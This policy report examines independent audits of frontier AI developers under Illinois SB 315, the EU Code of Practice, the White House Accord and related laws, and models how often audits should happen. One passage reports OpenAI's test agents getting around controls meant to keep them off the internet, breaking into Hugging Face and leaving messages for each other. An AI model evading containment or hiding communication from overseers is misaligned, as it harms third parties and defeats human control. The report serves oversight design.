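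Under the Act, from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, and it can be fined $1,000 a day for not filing one. The Act has no matching ban on operating without an audit.

From 1 January 2029, the emergency management agency must send the legislature an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act. That will be the first regular opportunity to fix the gaps on approval and access. The agency should have seen at least some audit reports by then.

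### Earlier attempts in California and New York

California's legislature approved a stronger version of the audit in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The Illinois clause closely resembles it, including the assessment of senior staff and the rule on keeping reports for five extra years. Unlike the Illinois clause, the California bill would have let the state's Attorney General see the unredacted audit report on request and required a state agency to write binding rules for how the audits were done. Developers would still have chosen their own auditors.

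Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, so the veto is weak evidence of what he thought of audits.

California passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025, and New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year. Neither law requires an independent audit; legislators removed audit clauses from earlier drafts of both before the final votes. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Illinois audit duty as having "no analog in California or New York law". Otherwise, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share a core template, with similar definitions and thresholds.

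Under the shared template, developers must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing a new model. They don't have to schedule any audits. A developer that used no third parties could comply by saying so, though this may embarrass it if its rivals all use outside testers.

This history is some evidence that audit requirements are harder to pass than disclosure rules. Legislators in both states agreed to require frameworks and incident reports only after dropping the audits. Illinois may have found it easier to require audits because developers were already preparing to meet the other duties elsewhere, and because it postponed the audits until 2028. The near-unanimous votes suggest that requiring audits had become much less contentious by 2026, at least in Illinois.

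### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It doesn't require outside evaluators. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's summary, groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, which rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures. That description fits the Act, but the accompanying code goes further.

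The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and companies can sign it to show how they will meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

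Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential business information. The company chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It doesn't need the office's approval beforehand.

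There are two exceptions. The first lets a company skip external evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through an adequate process. The new model must not do meaningfully better on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, and the company must not know of any other difference likely to raise the risk. The company makes this comparison itself, often using quick tests. The exception saves evaluators from repeating their work on minor updates, but if the company gets the comparison wrong, a model that needed external evaluation would go without it.

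The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, and the code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to look. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company can go ahead without an external evaluator, but it must justify this to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception is reasonable while there are few capable evaluators, but it gives developers little incentive to help more of them get started.

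The code ties its deadlines to individual models and does not require an annual audit. A company must deliver its Model Report when it releases a model, with limited room for delay, and must update the report if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The company must also conduct its own assessment of its overall safety framework at least every 12 months.

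European and Illinois reviewers would therefore examine different things. An evaluator working under the European code might spend three weeks testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen and learn nothing about how the company decides whether to release it, while an Illinois auditor might study those decisions closely without running any tests. A developer covered by both would get a broader review than either provides alone, although the code's evaluators might not return for months and the Illinois auditor comes only once a year.

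The AI Office receives the external evaluators' reports if they are available and confidentiality obligations allow it. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work, a power no Illinois official has. This is the closest any of these systems has come so far to letting a public authority pick the evaluator, but the power is meant for investigating particular concerns, not for routine reviews.

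### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of controls and audits. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

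The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders devotes one sentence to outside auditors. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The sentence doesn't set an audit interval, require auditors to be competent or define independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to show the findings to the government or the public.

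The accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the text, it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. The wording is loose enough that a company could probably keep its promise by continuing with an evaluator it already used. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that nobody audits the AI auditors. She runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but she is right that the accord has no test of who counts as an auditor.

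The companies have since agreed to some dates. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the administration's AI task force had adopted its charter, and on 3 December its members met representatives of the six companies. The White House statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises, gives these deadlines:

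| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The statement named no auditor for any of the companies. A deadline at the end of the month suggests that at least some of them hadn't yet hired one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, while still calling it nonbinding. Both descriptions seem right, because a company that misses a public deadline will have to explain itself to the White House and reporters but won't have broken any law.

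The order of the deadlines is a little awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor hired in December could help make the standards clear enough to check, but it might then end up reviewing controls it had helped design, which financial auditors are generally forbidden to do. None of the deadlines covers when an auditor must report or when the next audit is due.

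### Whether one audit could satisfy several rules

A developer can meet its duties under the Illinois Act by following a federal rule instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated that rule as equivalent. The federal rule must require incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would violate the Illinois Act.

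The White House Accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify under the Illinois clause, which covers a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" that requires independent audits. The accord is a voluntary promise with no system for reporting incidents. If Congress or a federal agency turned it into a rule, that rule would need incident reporting and much more detail about the audits before Illinois could accept it.

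A developer could still hire one firm for both jobs. An auditor who checks internal controls for the accord would gather much of the evidence that Illinois requires from 2028, so sharing the work would save money and staff time. The firm would have to meet the Illinois rules on competence and financial interest, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the Illinois report. The developer could keep the accord report private, so the firm would need to make sure that any serious finding in it also appeared in the Illinois report.

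None of the instruments requires a public authority to approve the auditor or the audit dates in advance.

| Instrument | Interval | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who approves the choice | Who sees the report | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual from 2028, with no date for delivery | The developer | Nobody | The board is not mentioned; the public and state receive a redacted copy | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
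| California SB 1047 | Annual from 2026 | The developer | Nobody, though a state agency would have set audit rules | The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted report | No; vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | The developer, if it uses outside evaluators | Nobody | The developer discloses how far outside evaluators were involved | The disclosure duties bind, but there is no audit duty |
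| EU Code of Practice | By model, with report updates at least every six months for the most capable; exceptions apply | The developer | Nobody in advance; the AI Office receives an explanation | The AI Office, where confidentiality allows; sometimes a public summary | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind |
| White House Accord | None stated | The company | Nobody | An independent committee of the company's board | No |

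## Which developers and systems a schedule would reach

An Illinois auditor examines a company's compliance with the law, while an evaluator working under the European code tests a single model. Anyone drawing up a schedule has to choose whether audits should review companies or individual models, and then decide which companies to include.

### A model, a system, a release or a company

A model is the set of weights that training produces. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can use. A release is a version of a model or system that a company makes available on a particular date. The company is the widest unit and includes unreleased models, computing hardware, security, and how managers make decisions.

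Developers have mostly preferred the narrower units. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outsiders checking a developer's tests of a model, running their own tests or supplying expertise the developer lacks. In these arrangements, the developer chooses the timing and depth of the work. The narrower units have advantages, because another tester can try to repeat the result and an outsider with little time can concentrate on the scores that matter most, such as one just below the developer's danger threshold.

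But a result for one system may not hold for another built on the same model. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is the developer's own figure and probably a best case, but an auditor who tested only the ChatGPT version could still badly underestimate the risk of the same model compromising infrastructure in a research environment.

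*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor describes one part of a company correctly but wrongly treats it as the whole. A company might relax a filter after the audit, or connect two safe components in an unsafe way. It might also protect its public product well but leave the stored weights open to theft, which would make the audited safeguards irrelevant. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

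Some risks come from decisions that no test of a model would reveal. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these messages were.

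An auditor who tested the main model involved might have found that it was good at hacking, and perhaps that it would break rules to finish a task. To discover that warnings weren't reaching the right people, the auditor would have had to interview staff and compare past alerts with what people did about them. The June decision may have looked reasonable at the time, and an auditor could easily have missed the weakness too. But an auditor allowed to examine only the model could not have found it.

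Brundage and colleagues favour company-wide audits for this reason, but they admit that such audits are harder and that auditors still need a standard method for combining evidence on models, hardware and decision-making into one judgement. A company-wide audit could also become a review of paperwork that gives little evidence of what the models can do. The best compromise is probably a schedule that lists companies and lets the auditor choose what to test from a complete inventory of each company's models and systems, known as an audit universe.

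### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it without offering it to anyone else. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this can be riskier than selling access to the same model. Companies often make internal use of "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Developers use these systems to help design new models, so decisions about internal use affect what the public gets later.

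Outsiders also get fewer warnings about internal models, because few people outside the company would see one misbehave. When a public chatbot misbehaves, customers, researchers and journalists notice.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. Auditors who came only before public releases would never have examined it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part, but with weaker safeguards against hacking than customers get, so an audit of the customer version wouldn't have covered that setup. OpenAI weakened the safeguards for a sensible reason, to measure the most its models could do. The company has since said it will run its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't release, CyberScoop reports.

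A fixed annual audit date might not have solved the problem. OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June, so an auditor who visited in January could have examined the company's testing procedures but not the model.

Existing and proposed laws cover internal use unevenly. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an open question" whether the European law includes such use. Kwon and Casper think the text points towards covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer might argue that this exception applies to a model used only to help design its successor. The proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act provides no way to enforce its rules against systems used only inside a company.

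California and New York mention internal use, but they apply some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" and don't define the word. The Illinois Act uses the same undefined word. An unreleased model can bring a company under the Illinois law, because the law counts models from the start of training. However, a developer must publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party. The public therefore gets no report on a model used only internally, although the state's risk summaries and the annual audit cover internal use.

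Auditing every internal model would be impractical. Developers produce many experimental versions and change them continuously, often with no release date to mark when one is finished. If each version needed an audit, research would slow down and auditors would spend most of their time on harmless experiments. A schedule could instead select models by their abilities and permissions. A model that was unusually good at hacking, or that could change company code or start training runs, would go on the auditor's inventory even if the company planned to use it for only a week.

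### Compute, revenue and distance from the frontier

A regulator also needs a rule for deciding which companies to audit. Illinois uses two tests, training compute and revenue, and a company must meet both. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by how far a system is behind the best one available.

The compute test applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. But compute is a proxy for ability, and a developer with a more efficient method can build an equally capable model while staying below the threshold.

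Early versions of this test counted only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model. Illinois also counts later training, but not the computing power a model uses when it runs, although developers can get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer. It is also unclear how the test treats a company that downloads someone else's model and trains it a little further. If the original developer's compute counts towards the total, a small company could reach the test's threshold with a few days' work. If it doesn't, a company could substantially extend a very powerful model without being covered by the law.

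The revenue test covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Regulators can check this figure in company accounts, and the threshold spares firms that would struggle to pay for an audit. Illinois adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large group can't avoid the test by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the test would miss a laboratory that raised billions from investors who don't control it, spent the money on a leading model and had almost no sales. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it also covers fast-growing companies late.

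The distance test covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). If the best system today scores 80 and the best a year ago scored 60, any system that scores at least 60 counts as frontier AI. The test comes closer to measuring what regulators care about, and its threshold rises as the technology improves.

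The distance test is harder to administer. Somebody has to choose the benchmarks, and a company may be the only one that knows how its unreleased models score. The threshold also depends on how fast the best systems improve. If last year's best system had scored 78 instead of 60, a system scoring 70 would fall outside the definition, even though it would be just as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that cruder measures can be easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also want whoever sets a threshold to be able to change it, but in Illinois changing the numbers would take a new law.

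### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical developers show how the tests differ. The large laboratory has the best model in the world, which it trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and annual revenue of $20 billion. The small laboratory used 2 × 10^26 operations and is a month behind, but its annual revenue is $60 million. The open-weight follower publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It used 8 × 10^25 operations, belongs to a group with annual revenue of $2 billion and is nine months behind. The biology company trained a model on genetic sequences with 10^24 operations and earns $15 million a year. Its model can't hold a conversation, but it could help an expert make a virus more dangerous.

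| Developer | Compute above 10^26? | Revenue above $500 million? | Within 12 months of the best? | Illinois audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small laboratory with a leading model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight follower | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maker of a narrow biological model | No | No | No | No |

Illinois would require only the large laboratory to have an audit. The small laboratory would still have to publish a basic report on each model it released and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor. The open-weight follower wouldn't need an audit because of its compute total, although it has plenty of money to pay for one.

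If meeting any one of the three tests were enough, the schedule would include every developer except the biology company, along with many companies that pose little danger. Plenty of ordinary businesses have revenue above $500 million, so the revenue test makes sense only in combination with another. The distance test alone would select the same three developers without including those businesses. However, Brundage and colleagues designed their audits mainly for companies that keep their weights private, and only part of their framework suits the open-weight follower. Anyone can already test the follower's published model, but users can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies.

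Lower thresholds still wouldn't cover the biology company, because the Illinois Act applies only to "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside that definition, even if a drug company with $10 billion in revenue had trained it with 10^27 operations. The distance test has the same gap because it uses general benchmarks.

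Brundage and colleagues suggest that a schedule could add separate tests for particular dangers. A biological test might cover any model that performs above a set level on tasks linked to making pathogens more harmful. The regulator would have to find such models before it could measure them. It could ask developers who train on certain kinds of biological data to register, then run a short screening test on their models and audit only those that did well. This would take specialist staff, but far fewer than auditing every company that makes biological software.

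### The case for leaving small firms out

The simplest reason to exclude small firms is cost. Even a light AAL-1 audit, which Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate at $300,000 to $600,000, would take 0.5% to 1% of the small laboratory's revenue and 2% to 4% of the biology company's. A start-up with $1 million in sales might have to spend 30% or more of its revenue, and could decide not to launch its product. The audit would also take up the time of engineers who may already be doing several jobs.

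Including more firms could also make everyone's audits worse. There are few qualified auditors, and a sudden rise in demand would encourage some of them to produce quick, superficial reports. Their time is better spent on laboratories with leading models than on start-ups that sell less capable chatbots.

These arguments support leaving out most small firms, but they don't justify a revenue test as strict as the Illinois one. The small laboratory in the example could afford an audit, and its model is nearly as capable as the best in the world. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The legislature could prepare for this now by scheduling developers according to the capability of their models and basing what each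 firm pays on its revenue, and an industry levy could cover the rest.

Any rule will misclassify some companies. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt companies that meet a threshold but pose little risk. It could also be useful to let the same regulators add a company that falls below every threshold but has built something dangerous.

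### Developers in other countries

The Illinois Act doesn't limit its definition of a developer to American companies. It bans any large frontier developer from operating without a disclosure statement if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. A foreign company that met this definition and sold access to its model there would need to file a statement. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. That is plausible for companies that want American customers.

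It is much less clear what Illinois could do about a foreign developer that only published its weights online. People in Chicago could download and run the model, but the developer might have no office, customers or money in the state. The Attorney General could sue, but might never collect a fine.

Auditors would face other barriers even if the company were willing. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework mentions third-party audits. Chinese law requires companies to store personal and "important" data in China, and sending it abroad can require a security assessment and government approval. American export controls and reviews of foreign investment create obstacles in the other direction. Auditors might also struggle to judge a company's safety culture in a language they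 don't speak, and neither government is likely to welcome inspectors from its main rival.

For these developers, a model-level review may be the only realistic option. An American evaluator can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it for dangerous capabilities without anyone's permission. But the evaluator can't find out what the company keeps for internal use or how it responds to warnings. A schedule should therefore record the result as a test of a model, not an audit of its developer. For a full audit, the two countries would probably have to accept each other's auditors or agree on a joint team.

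The Illinois Act also excludes government developers, both domestic and foreign, because it applies only to individuals and nongovernmental organisations. A government laboratory would therefore not appear on the schedule, however capable its models.

### Exemptions for a good record

Regulators with few inspectors may want to exempt companies with good records from routine audits. In 2012, for example, the UK government exempted English primary and secondary schools rated "outstanding", the highest of four grades, from routine inspection. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still visit if complaints, exam results or other data raised concerns, or if a school changed significantly. The exemption ended in 2020, and routine inspections resumed in September 2021 after the pandemic.

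Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports on 371 formerly exempt schools that had a full graded inspection in 2021/22. On average, inspectors had last visited more than 13 years earlier. Only 17% kept the outstanding grade, while 62% dropped to "good" and 21% fell to one of the two lowest grades. Inspectors also made 130 lighter visits to schools they had seen more recently, and at 59% of these they found signs that the school might no longer be outstanding.

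These figures probably exaggerate the decline across all exempt schools, because Ofsted started with those that had gone longest without an inspection. Later results were better. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 December 2023* shows that 20% of the formerly exempt schools inspected in 2022/23 stayed outstanding, as did 36% of those inspected in the first months of 2023/24. The share in the bottom two grades fell to 13% and then 5%.

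Ofsted had also changed its standards. More than four-fifths of the exempt schools had never had a full inspection under either of its two most recent sets of criteria, and about a fifth had earned their top grade in a lighter type of inspection. Some schools may therefore have received a lower grade without getting worse. Ofsted also had an interest in the outcome, because it had campaigned against the exemption for years. It published these caveats itself, however.

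One selection effect, though, should have made the schools left until 2021 better than average. Ofsted had repeatedly checked data on all of these schools and had already inspected many that looked worrying, so those left were the ones whose data had never raised enough concern for a full inspection. Yet 21% of the primary schools among them fell into the bottom two grades, compared with 10% of all primary schools at their most recent inspection. The secondary schools were about average, at 21% compared with 20% of all secondary schools.

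A fair comparison would need similar schools that were still being inspected. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2020* reports that 84% of the non-exempt outstanding schools inspected that year kept their grade, down from 93% the year before. These were nursery schools, special schools and units for pupils outside mainstream education, so the comparison is poor even though the gap is striking.

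The English results therefore don't prove that the exemption made schools worse. They do show that a top grade from 13 years ago was a poor guide to a school's current quality, and that checking data remotely missed many schools with problems. An AI regulator would have even less evidence, because nothing equivalent to exam results or parents' complaints exists for a model that only the company's staff can use. AI developers also change much faster than schools. A regulator might reasonably give a developer with a good record a lighter audit the following year, but should cancel the concession as soon as the developer started using a substantially more capable model, whether or not it planned to release it.

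## How often to audit and what should trigger a review

An audit of an AI developer can go out of date much sooner than a school's inspection grade. Anyone writing a schedule can use one of five rules to decide when the next review happens, or combine several.

| Rule | What sets the date | Hypothetical example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The calendar | An audit every January | The developer knows when to tidy up, and a big change may come in February |
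| Risk-based interval | A risk rating | Every six months for the developer with the most capable models, every two years for one far behind | The rating may be out of date |
| Event-triggered | A specified event | A review after each new model or serious break-in | Somebody has to notice the event and report it |
| Random | A lottery | A one-in-twelve chance of an audit each month | There is a 12% chance of no audit for two years |
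| Continuous | Nothing, because the review never stops | An evaluator with a desk in the developer's office | The evaluator may grow too friendly with the people under review |

Illinois chose a fixed interval. The European code relies mostly on events, with six-monthly updates for the most capable models as a backstop.

### Matching the frequency to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues would combine several rules for when to audit, depending on how fast each part of a company changes. Board oversight, safety culture, security and the rules for approving a release change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review, in which auditors check whether the company's controls worked and whether its managers made a sound decision. Some things, such as a model's settings or the way customers use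 it, change too fast for either approach, so software would monitor them continuously and alert the auditor if the system moved outside agreed limits.

They also want an audit conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. The auditor would state which model version, safety settings and means of access the conclusion covers, and what would count as a material change. If the developer then removed a filter that the conclusion depended on, the auditor would downgrade the conclusion pending another review. Similarly, an aviation company whose changes mean it no longer meets the conditions of its approval has to apply for an amendment.

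It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. If the definition is too broad, audit conclusions will lapse before anyone reads them. If it is too narrow, a developer could make ten small changes, each immaterial, and end up with a very different system. One way to limit this would be to compare each new version with the last audited version instead of the previous one.

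A regulator could also list some triggers in advance, such as a model scoring high on a test of dangerous capabilities or gaining permission to change the company's code. The list would miss some important changes, but it would give the developer less discretion to decide that nothing material had happened.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and that an audit takes place every T years. The chance that nothing material has changed by time t after an audit is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The average of that chance over the whole interval is the share of time in which the last audit still describes the system:

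(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With six changes a year and an annual audit, λT is 6 and the share is about 17%, or two months of the year. With quarterly audits, λT is 1.5 and the share is about 52%, so four times as many audits give about three times as much valid time. To reach 90%, auditors would have to finish a new audit about every 13 days.

The next table applies the formula to things that change at different speeds. The rates are illustrative.

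| What the auditor examines | Material changes per year | Annual audit | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of safety | 0.5 | 79% | 94% | 98% | Over 99% |
| The company's leading model | 6 | 17% | 52% | 79% | 94% |
| Settings and filters | 52 | 2% | 8% | 23% | 63% |

At these rates, an annual audit is enough for board oversight, and more frequent audits would add little. Even weekly audits of settings and filters would be out of date more than a third of the time, which is why Brundage and colleagues would leave those checks to software.

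The formula makes the strong assumptions that an audit is instantaneous and always correct, and that one material change makes its entire conclusion worthless. In practice, a new model might leave most of an auditor's security findings intact, so 17% is probably too pessimistic for a broad audit. The formula also assumes that changes are randomly spaced. If a developer released a model exactly every two months and the annual audit fell at an arbitrary point between releases, the audit's conclusions would last one month on average, or about 8% of the year.

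Publishing an audit report L years after the date it describes multiplies the share by e^(−λL). With six changes a year and a two-month delay, the share drops from 17% to 6% for annual audits and from 52% to 19% for quarterly ones.

Real delays can be longer than two months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At six material changes a year, the chance of no material change in 113 days would be 16%. Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

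### OpenAI's releases in 2026

OpenAI's main releases in the second half of 2026 provide a rough test of the formula. METR (2026) published its review of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and that date can stand in for the model's release date. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP. By 26 November it had also released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to *AI #196* by the blogger thezvi.

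An annual audit of OpenAI's newest model, finished on 1 July, would have stayed current for 64 days, or 18% of the following year. One finished on 1 September would have stayed current for two days. Quarterly audits finished on 1 July and 1 October would have been current for at most 120 of the 184 days from July to December, or 65%.

Two rounds of releases in the five months after June is a rate of about five a year. At that rate, the formula gives 20% for annual audits and 57% for quarterly ones. The match is fairly close, but two gaps between releases are far too few to confirm the formula. The result for an annual audit also depends heavily on the day it finishes.

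These dates also leave out minor updates and everything that OpenAI used only internally. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points out that a week after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally. An auditor who had just finished examining Astra, OpenAI's best public model, would have missed the better one.

### Reviews that start with an event

Event-triggered reviews can keep conclusions current with fewer audits than a fixed schedule. If every material change starts a two-week review and there are six changes a year, the conclusions would be current about 79% of the time. Monthly audits would match that but require twelve reviews a year instead of six. If each review happens before release, every public version can be a reviewed one.

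The reviews developers now allow before a release are quick because they are narrow. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess whether Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds, or how well the model's behaviour matched what its developers intended. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

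Incidents are harder to plan for, because investigators need to start quickly and may have an enormous amount of material to review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company first gave three outside researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The researchers had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than people. A schedule could set minimum terms for such investigations, so that investigators don't have to negotiate them during a crisis.

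Event-triggered reviews also depend on somebody reporting the event. A rule that relied on the judgement of OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, wouldn't have started a review after the June security alert. A regulator could reduce this problem by also accepting reports from employees and outside victims. It would still need regular audits to catch events that nobody had recognised.

### Predictable or surprise inspections

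*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) uses a mathematical model to work out when inspections should be predictable. In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks occasionally reset it, and the new quality is more likely to be high if the firm has been making an effort. Effort is costly, and outsiders can see neither the effort nor the quality. The firm benefits when outsiders believe its quality is high. An inspector can pay a fixed cost to find out the true quality and make it public.

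When an inspector announces a rule for timing inspections and wants the firm to keep making a full effort, the best rule depends on the main purpose of the inspections. If it is to learn about the firm, inspections should come at regular, predictable intervals. If it is to make the firm take care, they should come at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. If both purposes matter, the best rule can combine the two approaches, with a period of no inspections after each visit and then a constant chance of another.

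Regular visits are better than randomly timed ones for gathering information because knowledge goes out of date gradually. Random timing puts some visits too soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn, and leaves other gaps too long.

Random visits are better for incentives because the next one could always be tomorrow. On a fixed schedule, a firm has the least reason to take care just after an inspection, since the next one is far away and later events may undo today's work before anyone sees it. To keep the firm careful even then, the inspector has to schedule all visits closer together, which makes the pressure just before each visit stronger than necessary.

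As a simplified example, suppose that the value to the firm of today's effort halves with every 8.3 months until the next inspection, and that the firm takes care only if it expects at least half of that value to survive until then. A fixed schedule would need an inspection every 8.3 months, or 1.44 a year. Random inspections would need to happen only once a year on average, because some would come soon, while most of the value remained, and these would raise the expected value. The fixed schedule therefore needs 44% more inspections to give the firm the same incentive just after an inspection, when a fixed schedule's effect is weakest.

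An AI regulator wants both to learn about developers and to encourage them to be careful, so in the model, the best schedule combines a guaranteed audit with some random checks. However, the model's inspections are instantaneous and never wrong, while a real AI audit takes weeks, can be wrong, and is a surprise only on the first day. An auditor could keep some of the surprise by choosing at random which records to examine. If the developer had to preserve its logs, the auditor could arrive on a known date and ask for those from a randomly chosen week in the previous year, when it would be too late for the developer to change how it behaved that week.

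### Evidence from factories and hospitals

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to randomly choose about half of 960 industrial plants for extra inspections. This roughly doubled how often inspectors visited, but these plants complied only slightly more with pollution standards than the others.

The researchers think that the extra visits often went to the wrong plants. The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect based on what it knew about them, but the experiment required it to spread the extra visits at random across the chosen group. These visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator targeted itself. The regulator also tended to keep its severest penalties for extreme polluters, so moderate polluters had little to fear from an extra visit.

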